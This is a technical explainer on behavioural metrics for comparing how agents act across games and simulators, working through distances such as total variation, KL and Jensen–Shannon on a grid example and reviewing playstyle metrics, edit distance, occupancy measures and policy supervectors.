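# Behavioural metrics for comparing agents across games and simulators

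## What a behavioural metric measures

A behavioural metric turns records of play into a number for how differently two agents act. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in an environment, such as a chess program, a simulated robot, a language model working through a website, or a person at a keyboard. Researchers mostly compare agents by score, meaning games won, points collected or tasks finished. A score is easy to compute, but it leaves out how the agent achieved it. Scores alone therefore can't establish whether two training runs produced the same strategy, or whether a program plays like a person.

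### A small game

In a simple grid game, the player starts in the top-left corner of a five-by-five grid, moves one cell at a time, and collects a reward of 1 on reaching the bottom-right corner, which ends the episode. The *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment. In this game it is only the player's cell, while in poker it would include the cards and chips. The *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose an action in each state. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, write it as a function from states to actions and add that, strictly, it gives each possible action a probability. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of states and actions in all or part of a run. Many agents see only part of the state, such as their own hand of cards, so their trajectories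 contain observations instead of states.

The *return* is the total reward an agent collects in one episode. Designers often discount it so that later reward counts for less. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a small maze to explain experimental practice. The only reward is for reaching the goal, and each step of delay multiplies its value by γ, so an episode of T steps has a return of γ^(T−1). In a five-by-five maze of this kind, the shortest trip across takes eight moves, so with γ = 0.99 its return is 0.99^7, or about 0.932.

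Seventy routes take eight moves, and each earns a return of 0.932. One agent, Top, might walk along the top edge and then down the right side, while another, Left, walks down the left side and then along the bottom. Each route covers nine cells, but the two share only the start and the goal. We can't distinguish Top from Left with any statistic computed from returns, however many episodes we record.

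Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, make the same point with pairs of policies on their own five-by-five grid. The point also holds well beyond toy grids. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, studied language-model agents, each made up of a model and its harness, the software that manages its history, tools and planning. They compared the action sequences of eleven models on one household task in ALFWorld, a text simulator. All eleven succeeded. Of the five models closest to a reference model by the researchers' behavioural measure, four took the same short route as the reference model. Of five others, chosen because they were similar in size to the reference model, three took longer routes.

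### A description and a distance

A behavioural metric has two parts. A *behaviour description*, b(policy), often called a "behaviour characterisation" in papers, summarises how an agent acts as a vector or a probability distribution. A distance d takes two descriptions and returns a number. Kanervisto and colleagues require only that d be symmetric and never negative, though ideally it also grows as behaviour diverges. They also allow b to be random, since in practice it usually comes from a sample of runs.

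The choice of b largely determines what the metric measures. For the grid, b could be the final cell, the list of cells visited, or the probability of each action in each cell. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) recount in *Agent Spaces* how Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used an agent's final position in novelty search, a training method that favours agents that behave unlike earlier ones. Their agents had to find their way through mazes, and where an agent ends up is informative when many never reach the exit. In the grid, Top and Left both stop at the goal, so the distance between them is zero if b is the final cell. Lehman and Stanley also tried a richer description, the agent's position at intervals along its path, which does separate Top from Left.

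In mathematics, a metric is a distance that meets three conditions: only identical things are at distance zero, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). Behavioural metrics often fail one of these. Even where d is a true metric on descriptions, two different policies can share a description and so have distance zero. Raisbeck and colleagues point out that the "novelty metrics" of Lehman and Stanley were squared Euclidean distances, which violate the triangle inequality. This rarely matters for ranking pairs of agents by how different they are, but it can matter for clustering agents or drawing them on a map.

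### Three distances, worked on one choice

When the description is a probability distribution, authors commonly use total variation, Kullback–Leibler divergence or Jensen–Shannon distance. One binary choice is enough to show how these measures behave. In the start cell, agent A tosses a fair coin to choose between Top's route and Left's. Agent B takes Top's route with probability 0.9 and Left's with probability 0.1. Both agents always get a return of 0.932 and use the same two routes. They differ only in how often they take each one, which is a *graded difference*.

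Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability: ½(|0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1|) = 0.40. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the two agents' probabilities for any event. Some papers, including *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), omit the half, which gives 0.80 for the same pair.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages a log ratio over the choices one agent makes: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). For B measured against A, this gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. This is the average evidence that one observed choice by B provides that B, rather than A, is playing. The direction matters, since KL(A‖B) is 0.511 nats. Authors who need one figure for the pair combine the two directions. *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video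 Game Playing* (2018) was an early example, using a symmetric KL divergence between the action probabilities of two game-playing programs. Kanervisto and colleagues add the two directions, which would give 0.879 for A and B, while Fujikawa and colleagues take their mean, which would give 0.439.

KL(P‖Q) is infinite exactly when P gives some outcome a positive probability and Q gives it zero. This is a practical problem with small samples, which can miss outcomes that have a positive probability. Over ten episodes, an agent with B's true probabilities has about a 35% chance of never taking Left's route, which would make the estimated KL(A‖B) infinite. Kanervisto and colleagues found so many zeros in their counts of visited states that they used half the sum of absolute differences instead.

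Jensen–Shannon distance avoids the problem by comparing each agent with the average of the two, M, which gives some probability to everything that either agent does. For A and B, M is 0.7 and 0.3. In base-2 logarithms, KL(A‖M) is 0.126 and KL(B‖M) is 0.168. Their mean, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0.147, and its square root, the distance, is about 0.383. In base 2, the distance ranges from 0 to 1, reaching 1 only when the agents have no outcome in common. A reported value is hard to interpret without its base, because SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, lets users choose the base, and natural logarithms turn the same 0.383 into 0.319.

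Without the square root, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Top is 0.311 from A and A is 0.311 from Left, but Top is 1 from Left. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) contains this counterexample and a proof that the square root fixes the problem. With the square root, the two steps through A are 0.558 each, which add up to more than the direct distance of 1. Endres and Schindelin (2003) had introduced a closely related metric in *A new metric for probability distributions*.

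The table keeps A at 0.5/0.5 and varies B.

| B's probabilities | Total variation | KL(B‖A), nats | KL(A‖B), nats | Jensen–Shannon distance, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.085 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.383 |
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | infinite | 0.558 |

The gap in probability is a quarter as large in the top row as in the middle row. Total variation is also a quarter as large, and Jensen–Shannon distance is slightly less than a quarter as large. KL(B‖A), however, is only about an eighteenth as large, because KL is roughly proportional to the square of the gap when the gap is small. A KL value can therefore look negligible even when anyone watching a few hundred games would notice the difference.

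### Detail against portability

A behavioural metric for comparing agents across games should work in different environments without being redesigned. It should also capture differences of degree, like the one between A and B, which any rule that labels agents by their usual route would miss. It is hard to meet both requirements because making a metric portable means leaving out details specific to one game, and agents often differ in those details.

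In the grid example, descriptions of behaviour that apply to more games show less of the difference between A and B. The total variation between A and B is 0.40 when they are described by the route they take, but no other game has those two routes. The share of time spent in each cell can be computed in any game with a grid, but the total variation falls to 0.31 because both routes include the start and the goal. The share of moves in each direction would work in almost any game with a joystick, but the total variation is exactly zero because every shortest route consists of four moves right and four moves down. Episode length and return exist nearly everywhere, and they also give zero.

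A more detailed metric can recover the difference, but it can also be harder to apply to other games. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tracks how often language-model agents choose each type of action at each timestep, as well as over the whole episode. Comparing these per-timestep frequencies would put A and B 0.40 apart at each of the eight steps. However, the action types include scanning and measuring, which suit a game about exploring under uncertainty but have no obvious counterpart in chess.

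Under the data processing inequality, no transformation of the data can increase the divergence between two distributions, whether it merges categories, drops the order of events or adds noise. Van Erven and Harremoës give the result for KL, and *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) places total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence in one family that obeys it. The divergence between two agents on any description computed from trajectories therefore cannot exceed the divergence between their full trajectory distributions. This limit applies to true distributions, not to estimates. With only a few dozen episodes, a coarse description may still detect a difference more reliably than a fine one, because it pools counts that the fine one would spread over hundreds of cells.

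Researchers have disagreed about whether a behavioural metric should be specific to its domain. Lehman and Stanley, as quoted by Raisbeck and colleagues, held that "this measure must be fitted to the domain". Raisbeck and colleagues object that the results then depend on the beliefs of whoever chose the measure, and that nobody can separate the method from the problem or the practitioner. They prefer to describe an agent by its actions across a set of states, which any decision process supplies. They concede that choosing and weighting the states still requires judgement. Another weakness of comparing actions is that two agents can count as different because of what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches.

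More expressive metrics tend to be less general, but not always. Kanervisto and colleagues rate existing descriptions of behaviour for expressiveness and for whether they place requirements on the environment. They rate return as general but inexpressive. A full table of the transitions between states is expressive, but it takes a great deal of computation and suits only some environments. Their own method, which models the distribution of visited states, rates well on both criteria. However, its generality is limited because every agent under comparison must act in the same environment.

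### Two kinds of transfer

The word "transfer" can mean two things for a behavioural metric. *Transfer of the method* means that the same procedure works in a new environment. *Transfer of the finding* means that a difference between agents in one environment also appears in another. A metric's method can transfer without giving any reason to expect that its findings will.

If A and B move to a ten-by-ten grid and keep the same habits and preferences, the cell-visit description still works unchanged, but the distance between them rises from 0.31 to 0.36. The distance rises because the start and the goal make up a smaller part of a longer route. Using the same formula in two environments therefore does not make the results comparable. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), a study of humans and language agents over repeated games, addresses a similar problem. It pairs game-specific metrics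 with two cross-game metrics for whether players move from locally tempting actions to globally stronger ones. Raw move values are on a different scale in each game, so the cross-game comparison uses normalised values.

The formula cannot determine whether B would still favour the top edge in a maze with a different layout, so this has to be tested. The evidence from Fujikawa and colleagues is mixed. They described 100 language models by how probable each model found a fixed set of recorded ALFWorld actions, then predicted each model's success rate from the models with the most similar descriptions. The predictions correlated with the true success rates at 0.88 on new ALFWorld tasks, 0.76 in TextWorld, another text-based environment, 0.69 on BFCL, a test of function calling, and 0.28 on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. On MiniWoB++, parameter count alone reached 0.64. This is an indirect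 test, because success rate is only one consequence of behaviour. Still, similarity in one text environment predicted success well in another and poorly on web pages.

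## Comparing the actions agents choose in the same situations

The most direct way to compare two agents is to look at what each does in the same situation. *Policy distance* is the average difference between their action probabilities over a shared set of states. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, give a general definition, which for a finite set of states is

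d(π₁, π₂) = Σ p(s) · D(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s)).

Here π₁(·|s) is the first agent's probability for each action in state s, D is a distance between distributions, such as total variation, and p(s) is the weight of state s. The weights add up to 1.

### Which states count

Zhang and colleagues advise only that p cover the states of interest, but the choice of p can change the result more than the choice of D does. In the grid game, A and B differ only in how often they pick each route in the start cell. The total variation between them is 0.40 in that cell and zero in every other cell on their two routes.

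| States that count | Policy distance between A and B |
|---|---|
| The start cell only | 0.40 |
| Every cell, weighted by how often the agents act in it | 0.05 |
| The 15 cells on the two routes, equally (leaving out the goal) | 0.027 |
| All 24 cells except the goal, equally | 0.017 to 0.392 |

The last row is a range because A and B never enter the nine inner cells, so recordings of their play can't show how they would act there. The distance is 0.017 if they would act alike in those cells and 0.392 if they would always choose different actions.

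Comparing A and B only at the start cell shows their difference most clearly, but choosing that cell requires already knowing where they differ. Weighting by visits doesn't require this knowledge, but it dilutes the difference. In a game with thousands of decisions, a difference in one decisive choice would barely affect the average.

Researchers who can query their agents freely can use one fixed set of states for all of them, which makes the distances between agents comparable. Fujikawa and colleagues did much the same when they scored language models on the same recorded actions. Researchers can't query a person or a closed program this way, so they have to use states that appear in both agents' recordings.

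### Wasserstein distance

Total variation and KL divergence ignore how similar two actions are. Suppose that on the same bend, one driver always steers 10 degrees to the left, a second always steers 11 degrees and a third always steers 40. The total variation between any two of them is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, although the first two steer almost identically.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how similar the actions are. It is the least work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another, as if they were piles of earth, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels. By this measure, the first driver is at distance 1 from the second and 30 from the third. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the average distance travelled, while the 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, is the square root of the average squared distance. For two normal distributions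 of a single quantity, such as steering angle, W₂² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation. W₂ is therefore greater than zero when two drivers steer the same way on average but one steers less steadily.

To use the Wasserstein distance W₁, someone has to supply the distances between actions. Steering angles have a natural scale, but there is no obvious distance between jumping and opening an inventory. If every pair of different actions is at distance 1, W₁ equals total variation. W₁ therefore improves on simpler measures only when the designer knows something about how similar the actions are, and that knowledge may not carry over to another game.

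### Edit distance between action sequences

Jackson and Daley (2019), in *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights*, compared the order in which agents act, which avoids having to match states. They wanted a behaviour description for novelty search that required no knowledge of the environment. They wrote each episode as a string, with one character for the action in each frame and an x for every unused frame after the agent died. They then compared episodes by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.

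In their example, x12345 and 12345x are two edits apart, because deleting the x from the front and adding one at the end turns the first into the second. A position-by-position comparison finds six differences, and a comparison of action frequencies finds none. In the grid, Top's moves (RRRRDDDD) and Left's (DDDDRRRR) are eight edits apart, although both agents move right and down equally often.

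Computing Levenshtein distance takes time proportional to the square of the string's length, and these strings ran to 20,000 frames. So Jackson and Daley cut them into segments of 500 frames and added up the distances between corresponding segments. This makes the measure less tolerant of delays. If one agent does everything a frame later than another, the full strings are two edits apart, but the distances across the 40 segments can add up to 80.

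The method requires only a list of possible actions, so it worked unchanged on four Atari games (Assault, Asteroids, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders). Jackson and Daley bred neural networks with a genetic algorithm, choosing parents by how far their action strings were from an archive of earlier ones. The resulting agents scored significantly lower than agents bred for score in every game except Space Invaders. However, they survived longer in Assault (5,242 frames on average against 3,538) and in Space Invaders (1,552 against 1,264), where they also used obstacles more regularly. Surviving longer changes the number of x's in the string, so the metric might have measured little more than lifespan. Jackson and Daley checked this with a small experiment on Ms. Pac-Man, in which selection by lifespan and selection by edit distance led to different average scores after generation 160.

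A variant that bred agents for high scores and used the archive only when progress stalled was more successful. At that point it restarted from the archived agents whose action strings differed most from the current population's. This nearly doubled the score in Space Invaders, from 615 to 1,211, and raised the score in Ms. Pac-Man from 3,385 to 3,700. Scores in the other two games did not change significantly.

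Edit distance is less suited to measuring graded differences between agents that act at random. An episode by A and an episode by B follow different routes half the time, as do two episodes by A, so the average edit distance is 4 in both cases. Two episodes by B average only 1.44 edits apart, so separating the agents requires comparing the distances between them with the distances within each agent. Action strings also depend on the situations the game presents. A player who always dodges towards open space will produce different strings when the enemies appear in different places, even though the policy has not changed.

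### The playstyle metric

*An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2021) compares two players' actions only in situations they share, which it identifies from screen recordings. The method doesn't require access to either player's policy or a description of the styles in advance. Matching situations is difficult because two recordings of a video game rarely contain exactly the same image. Even shrinking the screen to 8 by 8 pixels with 16 levels of brightness leaves 16⁶⁴ possible images.

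Lin and colleagues first train a neural network to convert screens into discrete codes. The network builds on the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a grid of features, replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and learns by trying to rebuild the image from those entries. The standard version produces far too many codes for two players to share any, so they add layers that compress the image further and reduce the number of possible codes to about a million (2²⁰). They also train the network to predict the player's action from the code, which helps the code retain the details that matter for decisions.

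This second training goal was essential. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that brings the work together, reports that without it, the average number of codes shared by two recordings of a racing game fell from about 187 to 1.4. Accuracy at telling apart five levels of unsteady driving fell from 72.67% to 40.93%, where guessing would give 20%.

The metric keeps only the codes that occur at least twice in each recording, because one action is little evidence of a player's tendencies. For each of these codes, it computes the W₂ distance between the two players' actions. For continuous controls, Lin and colleagues fit a normal distribution to each player's actions. For discrete controls, they take the Euclidean distance between the two lists of action probabilities. They also call this W₂, but it doesn't account for how similar two actions are, so steering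 left is as far from steering left while braking as it is from steering right.

The last step averages these distances, weighting each code by how often it occurs. The metric computes this average once with each player's frequencies and takes the mean of the two results. Lin and colleagues give an example with three shared codes, at which the players' actions are 1.225, 0.707 and 0.707 apart. The codes occur three, two and one times in one recording and two, one and two times in the other. The weighted distance is 0.940, while counting each code equally would give 0.880. Dropping codes that occur only once in either recording leaves only the first code and raises the distance to 1.225. In the same racing game, the metric identified five driving speeds with 91.20% accuracy when weighting by frequency, against 76.00% with equal weights.

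### Tests on racing and Atari games

To test the metric, Lin and colleagues made two sets of recordings for every player and checked how often a recording's nearest neighbour in the other set came from the same player. In the racing experiments, each recording contained 1,024 screen observations, each paired with an action.

The first game was TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The 25 rule-based drivers combined five target speeds with five levels of random noise in steering and acceleration. The metric identified the right driver in 69.73% of trials, compared with 4% for guessing. Its accuracy was 91.20% when only speed varied and 81.33% when only noise varied. Comparing raw pixels or shrunken screens did no better than guessing, because the recordings had no images in common.

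Lin and colleagues used human players in RGSK, a racing game built in the Unity engine, and asked six at a time to keep to their own style in one aspect of driving. Accuracy in identifying the player was 93.11% for the use of nitro boosts, 99.83% for driving on road or grass, 99.67% for position on the track and 99.56% for cornering, where guessing would give 16.67%. People who are deliberately keeping to a style are probably easier to identify than people who are simply playing. In a comparison of distances on nitro use, accuracy was 95.28% with W₁ (here the sum of absolute differences in probability), 76.78% with the mean of the two KL directions and only 37.44% with KL in one direction. A likely reason for KL's lower accuracy is that one sample can miss rare actions that appear in the other.

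In seven Atari games, the task was to identify one of 20 trained agents. Four learning algorithms produced these agents, with five random starts each. Accuracy ranged from 79.72% in Space Invaders to 98.65% in Asterix. Atari games have little randomness, so even shrunken screens often matched, and using them was slightly more accurate than using the learned codes in Ms. Pac-Man and Pong.

These results show that the procedure works in quite different games, although each game requires training a new encoder on data such as 14,502 human observation–action pairs for TORCS or 100 episodes by one agent for each Atari game. The results also concern identification, and a metric can reliably place a player nearest to their own earlier games even if larger distances don't correspond to larger differences in behaviour.

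### Later refinements

Using too few codes makes the metric lump together situations that call for different actions, while using too many leaves players with hardly any codes in common. In TORCS, accuracy on the five noise levels was 38.28% when every screen had the same code, 78.27% with 2¹⁶ codes and 55.73% with 2⁶⁴.

Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024) respond in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* by using three levels of detail at once: a single code for all situations, the 2²⁰ codes, and a much finer set. The table gives the percentage of recordings that each version identified correctly. The version in the "one code" column amounts to comparing how often players use each action, regardless of the situation.

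| Game | 2021 result | 2021 metric, rerun in 2024 | One code for all screens | Three levels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS, 25 drivers | 69.73 | 73.3 | 35.1 | 77.5 |
| RGSK, 24 players | not tested | 79.2 | 81.0 | 93.5 |
| Asterix | 98.65 | 99.9 | 25.2 | 100 |
| Breakout | 93.83 | 99.4 | 32.7 | 99.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 93.85 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Pong | 91.55 | 92.1 | 49.9 | 92.4 |
| Qbert | 94.58 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
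| Seaquest | 93.87 | 99.7 | 82.0 | 99.9 |
| Space Invaders | 79.72 | 98.7 | 73.1 | 99.9 |

Rerunning the old metric reproduces most of the apparent improvement since 2021 in the Atari games, so the refinement added little there, though it helped more in TORCS. In RGSK the gain came from no longer dropping rare codes, since the 2²⁰ codes alone reached 93.7% once rare ones were kept. The "one code" column shows that counting button presses is enough to tell the 20 agents apart in Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert, so high accuracy in those games is not evidence that matching situations helps. Asterix and Breakout provide much better evidence.

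The second refinement converts each distance d into a similarity, e^(−d), which is 1 for identical behaviour and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Lin and colleagues motivate it with findings in psychology that people are less sensitive to differences between large quantities than between small ones. They first divide each distance by the average distance observed in the comparison, so an average distance always has a similarity of about 0.37. They argue that this makes values easier to interpret across games, although a similarity of 0.37 in two games means only that each distance is average for its own game, and the distances themselves may be quite different.

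The third refinement accounts for how many situations the players share. It multiplies the average similarity by the Jaccard index, which is the number of codes that occur in both recordings divided by the number that occur in either. The resulting measure, Playstyle Similarity, exceeded 90% accuracy with 512 observation–action pairs, less than half an episode of the games tested.

They also tested whether the similarity values reflect how much drivers differ. Using the slowest and steadiest TORCS driver as the reference, they checked whether similarity fell steadily along each row and column of the five-by-five table of speeds and noise levels. It did in nine of the ten rows and columns with Playstyle Similarity, compared with three with the 2021 metric. When the reference was the driver in the middle of the table, the counts dropped to three and two. Playstyle Similarity can therefore track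 increasing differences from one extreme, but it is much less reliable when drivers differ from the reference in both directions.

### When agents share few situations

If two recordings have no codes in common, the 2021 metric is undefined. A small overlap is also a problem because, as Lin notes, its cause can't be determined from its size alone. The players' styles may have taken them to different parts of the game, or the game's randomness or an opponent's moves may have sent them there.

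Comparing agents only in shared situations can also hide large differences. Top and Left both act only in the start cell, where they always choose differently, so their playstyle distance is √2 (1.414), the largest possible value. A third agent might take one step along the top edge before going down to the bottom row and across. This agent and Top both act in two cells, choosing the same action in the first and different actions in the second. Their distance is half as large, 0.707, although their routes share only one more cell than those of Top and Left. The longer two agents agree before they separate for good, the smaller their distance, however differently they play afterwards.

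Multiplying by the Jaccard index handles this by treating every unshared situation as a complete difference. That works when players' choices determine which situations they reach, but it reduces accuracy in 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle that adds a random tile after every move. Lin and colleagues saved ten versions of one agent during its training and tried to identify the version from a single episode, using whole boards as the states. The 2021 metric succeeded 98.90% of the time and the Jaccard index alone 49.22%. Playstyle Similarity succeeded 71.26% of the time, because multiplying by the overlap added noise.

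The overlap also depends on the encoder. Lin tested one version on ordinary photographs and found that random noise with a standard deviation of 2 changed the codes of 20% to 29% of them, depending on the encoder's configuration. If noise affects game screens similarly, two nearly identical situations can fail to match for reasons unrelated to style. This helps explain why Playstyle Similarity values can look so low. In the TORCS test, two samples from the same driver had a similarity of only 0.0753, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the most different driver scored 0.0337. These values are useful for ranking drivers, but they are not probabilities that two drivers behave alike.

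More data can make up for a small overlap in situations. In Go, Lin and colleagues tried to identify 200 human players from their moves. With one game per player in each set of recordings, no version of the metric exceeded 3% accuracy. With 100 games, the 2021 metric reached 96.5% on whole games using a fairly large set of codes. The smallest set reached 97.0% on the first ten moves but only 50.0% on whole games, so the right number of codes depended on the part of the game compared.

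### Actions, transitions and values

Two agents can choose different actions that have the same effect, or similar actions that lead to very different results. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared policy distance with two alternatives that average over states in the same way. The *influence metric* compares the probabilities of each possible next state, so it measures how the agents' choices affect the environment. The *value metric* compares the agents' expected returns from each state.

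Agents with the same action probabilities always have the same transition probabilities. If reward depends only on the state, agents with the same transition probabilities also have the same values. Comparing transitions instead of actions can therefore miss differences between agents, and comparing values can miss more.

Zhang and colleagues tried the metrics on pairs of deterministic policies in three five-by-five grids, averaging over all cells. Two of the grids came from Kanervisto and colleagues' work on policy supervectors, which describe agents by the states they visit. In the Distinct Policies grid, the value metric did not detect the difference between two policies that behaved differently but did equally well. In Doorway, the action metric did not reflect how much the policies differed in their effects and outcomes. Concentrating the weights on a few key states might fix this, but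 those states cannot be identified from action probabilities alone. In the third grid, Key Action, the agent earns its reward only by moving right in one cell. Comparing how often the agents visited each state in this grid did not reveal the difference in their transitions.

The researchers also made the grids increasingly random. The action metric did not change, because it depends only on the agent's choice and not on what happens afterwards. If the grid game replaced half of all moves with random ones, A and B would still be 0.40 apart in the start cell, but the difference in where they went next would be halved. The value metric quickly stopped separating the policies. Only the influence metric distinguished both policies in every grid at every level of randomness.

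That evidence is limited because it comes from three tiny grids, one of which Zhang and colleagues designed themselves. The influence metric also, by definition, cannot distinguish between actions that have the same effect. In a corner of the grid, for example, walking into either wall leaves the player in place, so the metric treats the two actions as the same behaviour, even if a habit of choosing one of them would help identify the player. It is also harder to compute because it requires transition probabilities. In larger environments, Zhang and colleagues instead compared sampled pairs of consecutive states, which mixes the effect of each choice with differences in where the agents had been.

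Their later experiments suggest that the best metric depends on what it is used for. The action metric worked best for limiting how much a policy changes in one training update, and the influence metric worked best for encouraging variety in a population of agents. The value metric was best at predicting the returns of strong policies after training only on weak ones. In a simulated lunar lander, its prediction error was 0.047 when the training data came from the weakest 20% of policies, compared with 0.091 for the influence metric and 0.137 for the action metric.

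## Comparing agents by the states they visit

Comparing actions leaves out what the environment does with them. A *state-visit distribution* takes this into account because it records how often an agent is in each state. For an episode with time steps 0 to T, the share for state s is

d(s) = (1/(T+1)) · Σ P(sₜ = s),

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in s at time t. Researchers usually call this an occupancy measure. Many count pairs of states and actions instead of states alone, a version that *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes as a policy's "footprint". In the grid game, Top and Left each visit nine cells and share two, so the total variation between their state-visit distributions is 7/9, or about 0.78.

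### Three cases where actions mislead

In 2020, Kanervisto and colleagues used three small grids to argue for comparing agents by the states they visit. In each grid, they compared two fixed policies both by the probability of each action in each cell and by the share of time spent in each cell over 10,000 episodes.

On one grid, two policies did equally well but behaved differently. As the researchers made the environment more random, the agents' choices had less effect, until both agents were effectively wandering at random. The distance between their state visits therefore shrank, but the distance between their actions stayed high.

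Averaging action differences over all states can understate how differently two agents behave. Suppose two agents act alike in 24 cells of a 25-cell grid, but in the remaining cell, beside a doorway, one goes through and the other turns back. If every cell counts equally, the average total variation between their actions is only 0.04. But if each episode has 20 time steps and the agents visit no cells in common after the first five, the total variation between their state visits is 0.75.

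In the remaining grid, the policies differed only in cells that neither agent could reach. The agents behaved identically, so their state visits matched, but the action distance was high. Weighting cells by how often the agents visit them would fix this case, though not the random one. The drawback of ignoring unreachable cells is that the agents would act differently there if someone later opened the closed-off area, and no one could have predicted this from their earlier visits.

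### What visit counts leave out

Two agents that circle the edge of the grid in opposite directions spend the same share of time in each cell, so their state visits are identical. Counting state–action pairs separates them completely. Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, restate a theorem that explains why such pairs are so informative. If x(s, a) is the share of time an agent spends taking action a in state s, then

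π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. The pairs therefore determine the whole policy, provided that the agent's choice depends only on the current state and that the agent reaches the state at all.

Many agents have memory, including people and most language-model agents, and for them the order of events matters. Suppose an agent called Stay tosses a coin to choose the upper or lower side of the grid, passes through the centre cell, and continues on the same side. Another agent, Switch, also tosses a coin but changes sides at the centre. Over many episodes, both visit every cell equally often and choose each action equally often in each cell. Even state–action counts can't distinguish them, although Switch never takes any of the paths that Stay takes.

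### Behaviour embeddings

One solution is to summarise each episode, then combine the summaries. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) uses a function Φ that turns a trajectory into a point, such as its final state, its total reward or its list of actions. An agent's *behaviour embedding* is the distribution of these points over its episodes. The distance between two agents is the Wasserstein distance between their embeddings. The designer chooses the cost of moving from one point to another.

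For Stay and Switch, Φ could be the number of visits to each cell in an episode, and the cost could be the sum of the absolute differences between two episodes' counts. Any episode by Stay then differs from any episode by Switch in six cells, three that only Stay visits and three that only Switch visits. The distance between the agents is therefore 6, although their average visits are identical. Pacchiano and colleagues show that with this Φ and cost, the distance is never smaller than the summed difference in average visit counts. If Φ were instead the final cell, the distance would be zero.

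The calculation also produces *behavioural test functions*, which give high scores to trajectories that are common for one agent and rare for the other. Researchers can use these scores to find the episodes that account for a difference between the agents. The framework also has an action-based version that, like policy distance, uses a chosen set of states.

Pacchiano and colleagues mainly used the distances to improve training. They replaced the KL limit on policy changes in trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm, with a Wasserstein penalty, which improved performance on all six control tasks they tried. But Φ in that experiment was a list of actions, so the result is not evidence for comparing states. In two other tasks, where a barrier stood between the agent and its goal, the training method rewarded agents for differing from earlier versions of themselves. It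 was the only method tested that reached the goal in both. Φ was the final position in the task with a moving point and a record of accumulated reward in the task with a four-legged robot, so the designers still had to choose a description for each task. Kanervisto and colleagues objected that the effect of this choice on the results was unclear.

### Policy supervectors

Kanervisto and colleagues wanted a description that didn't require that choice and also worked for continuous states, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. Dividing each variable into ten intervals and counting visits to each resulting cell works for three or four variables, but a simulated walker with 24 variables would need 10²⁴ cells. A single Gaussian, or bell curve, is easy to fit but can't properly describe an agent that divides its time between two distant regions. A mixture of several Gaussians can,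 but calculating the KL divergence between two mixtures requires sampling that takes a lot of computation.

They found a cheaper method in speaker recognition, where software fits one general model of speech and then adjusts it to each voice. Their version for agents, the *policy supervector*, has four steps:

1. Record several episodes by every agent and pool all the states.
2. Fit a mixture of K Gaussian components to the pool. Component k has a weight wₖ, a mean μₖ and a covariance Σₖ, which describes its spread.
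3. For each agent, work out how strongly each of its states belongs to each component. Adding up these memberships gives a count nₖ, and averaging the states with the memberships as weights gives the agent's own mean, Eₖ. Then move the component's mean towards Eₖ: μ̂ₖ = αₖEₖ + (1 − αₖ)μₖ, where αₖ = nₖ/(nₖ + r).
4. Join the adjusted means into one long vector, and compare agents i and j by d(i, j) = ½ Σ wₖ (μ̂ₖⁱ − μ̂ₖʲ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (μ̂ₖⁱ − μ̂ₖʲ).

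The relevance factor r, which was 16 in all the experiments, controls how much data it takes to move a mean. Suppose a component has a mean of 0 and an agent has 48 observations in it with a mean of 0.4. Then α is 48/(48 + 16) = 0.75, and the adjusted mean is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.3. If another agent's mean stays at 0, and the component has a variance of 0.09 and a weight of 0.2, it adds ½ × 0.2 × 0.3²/0.09 = 0.1 to the distance. The total distance is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two adjusted mixtures, and unlike KL divergence it is the same in both directions.

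The adjustment limits the effect of small samples, since four observations with the same mean would move the component only to 0.08. But 480 observations would move it to 0.387, so two copies of one agent can appear different if one is recorded for longer. Giving each agent the same number of episodes, as Kanervisto and colleagues did in their main tests, doesn't fully prevent this because episodes can differ in length.

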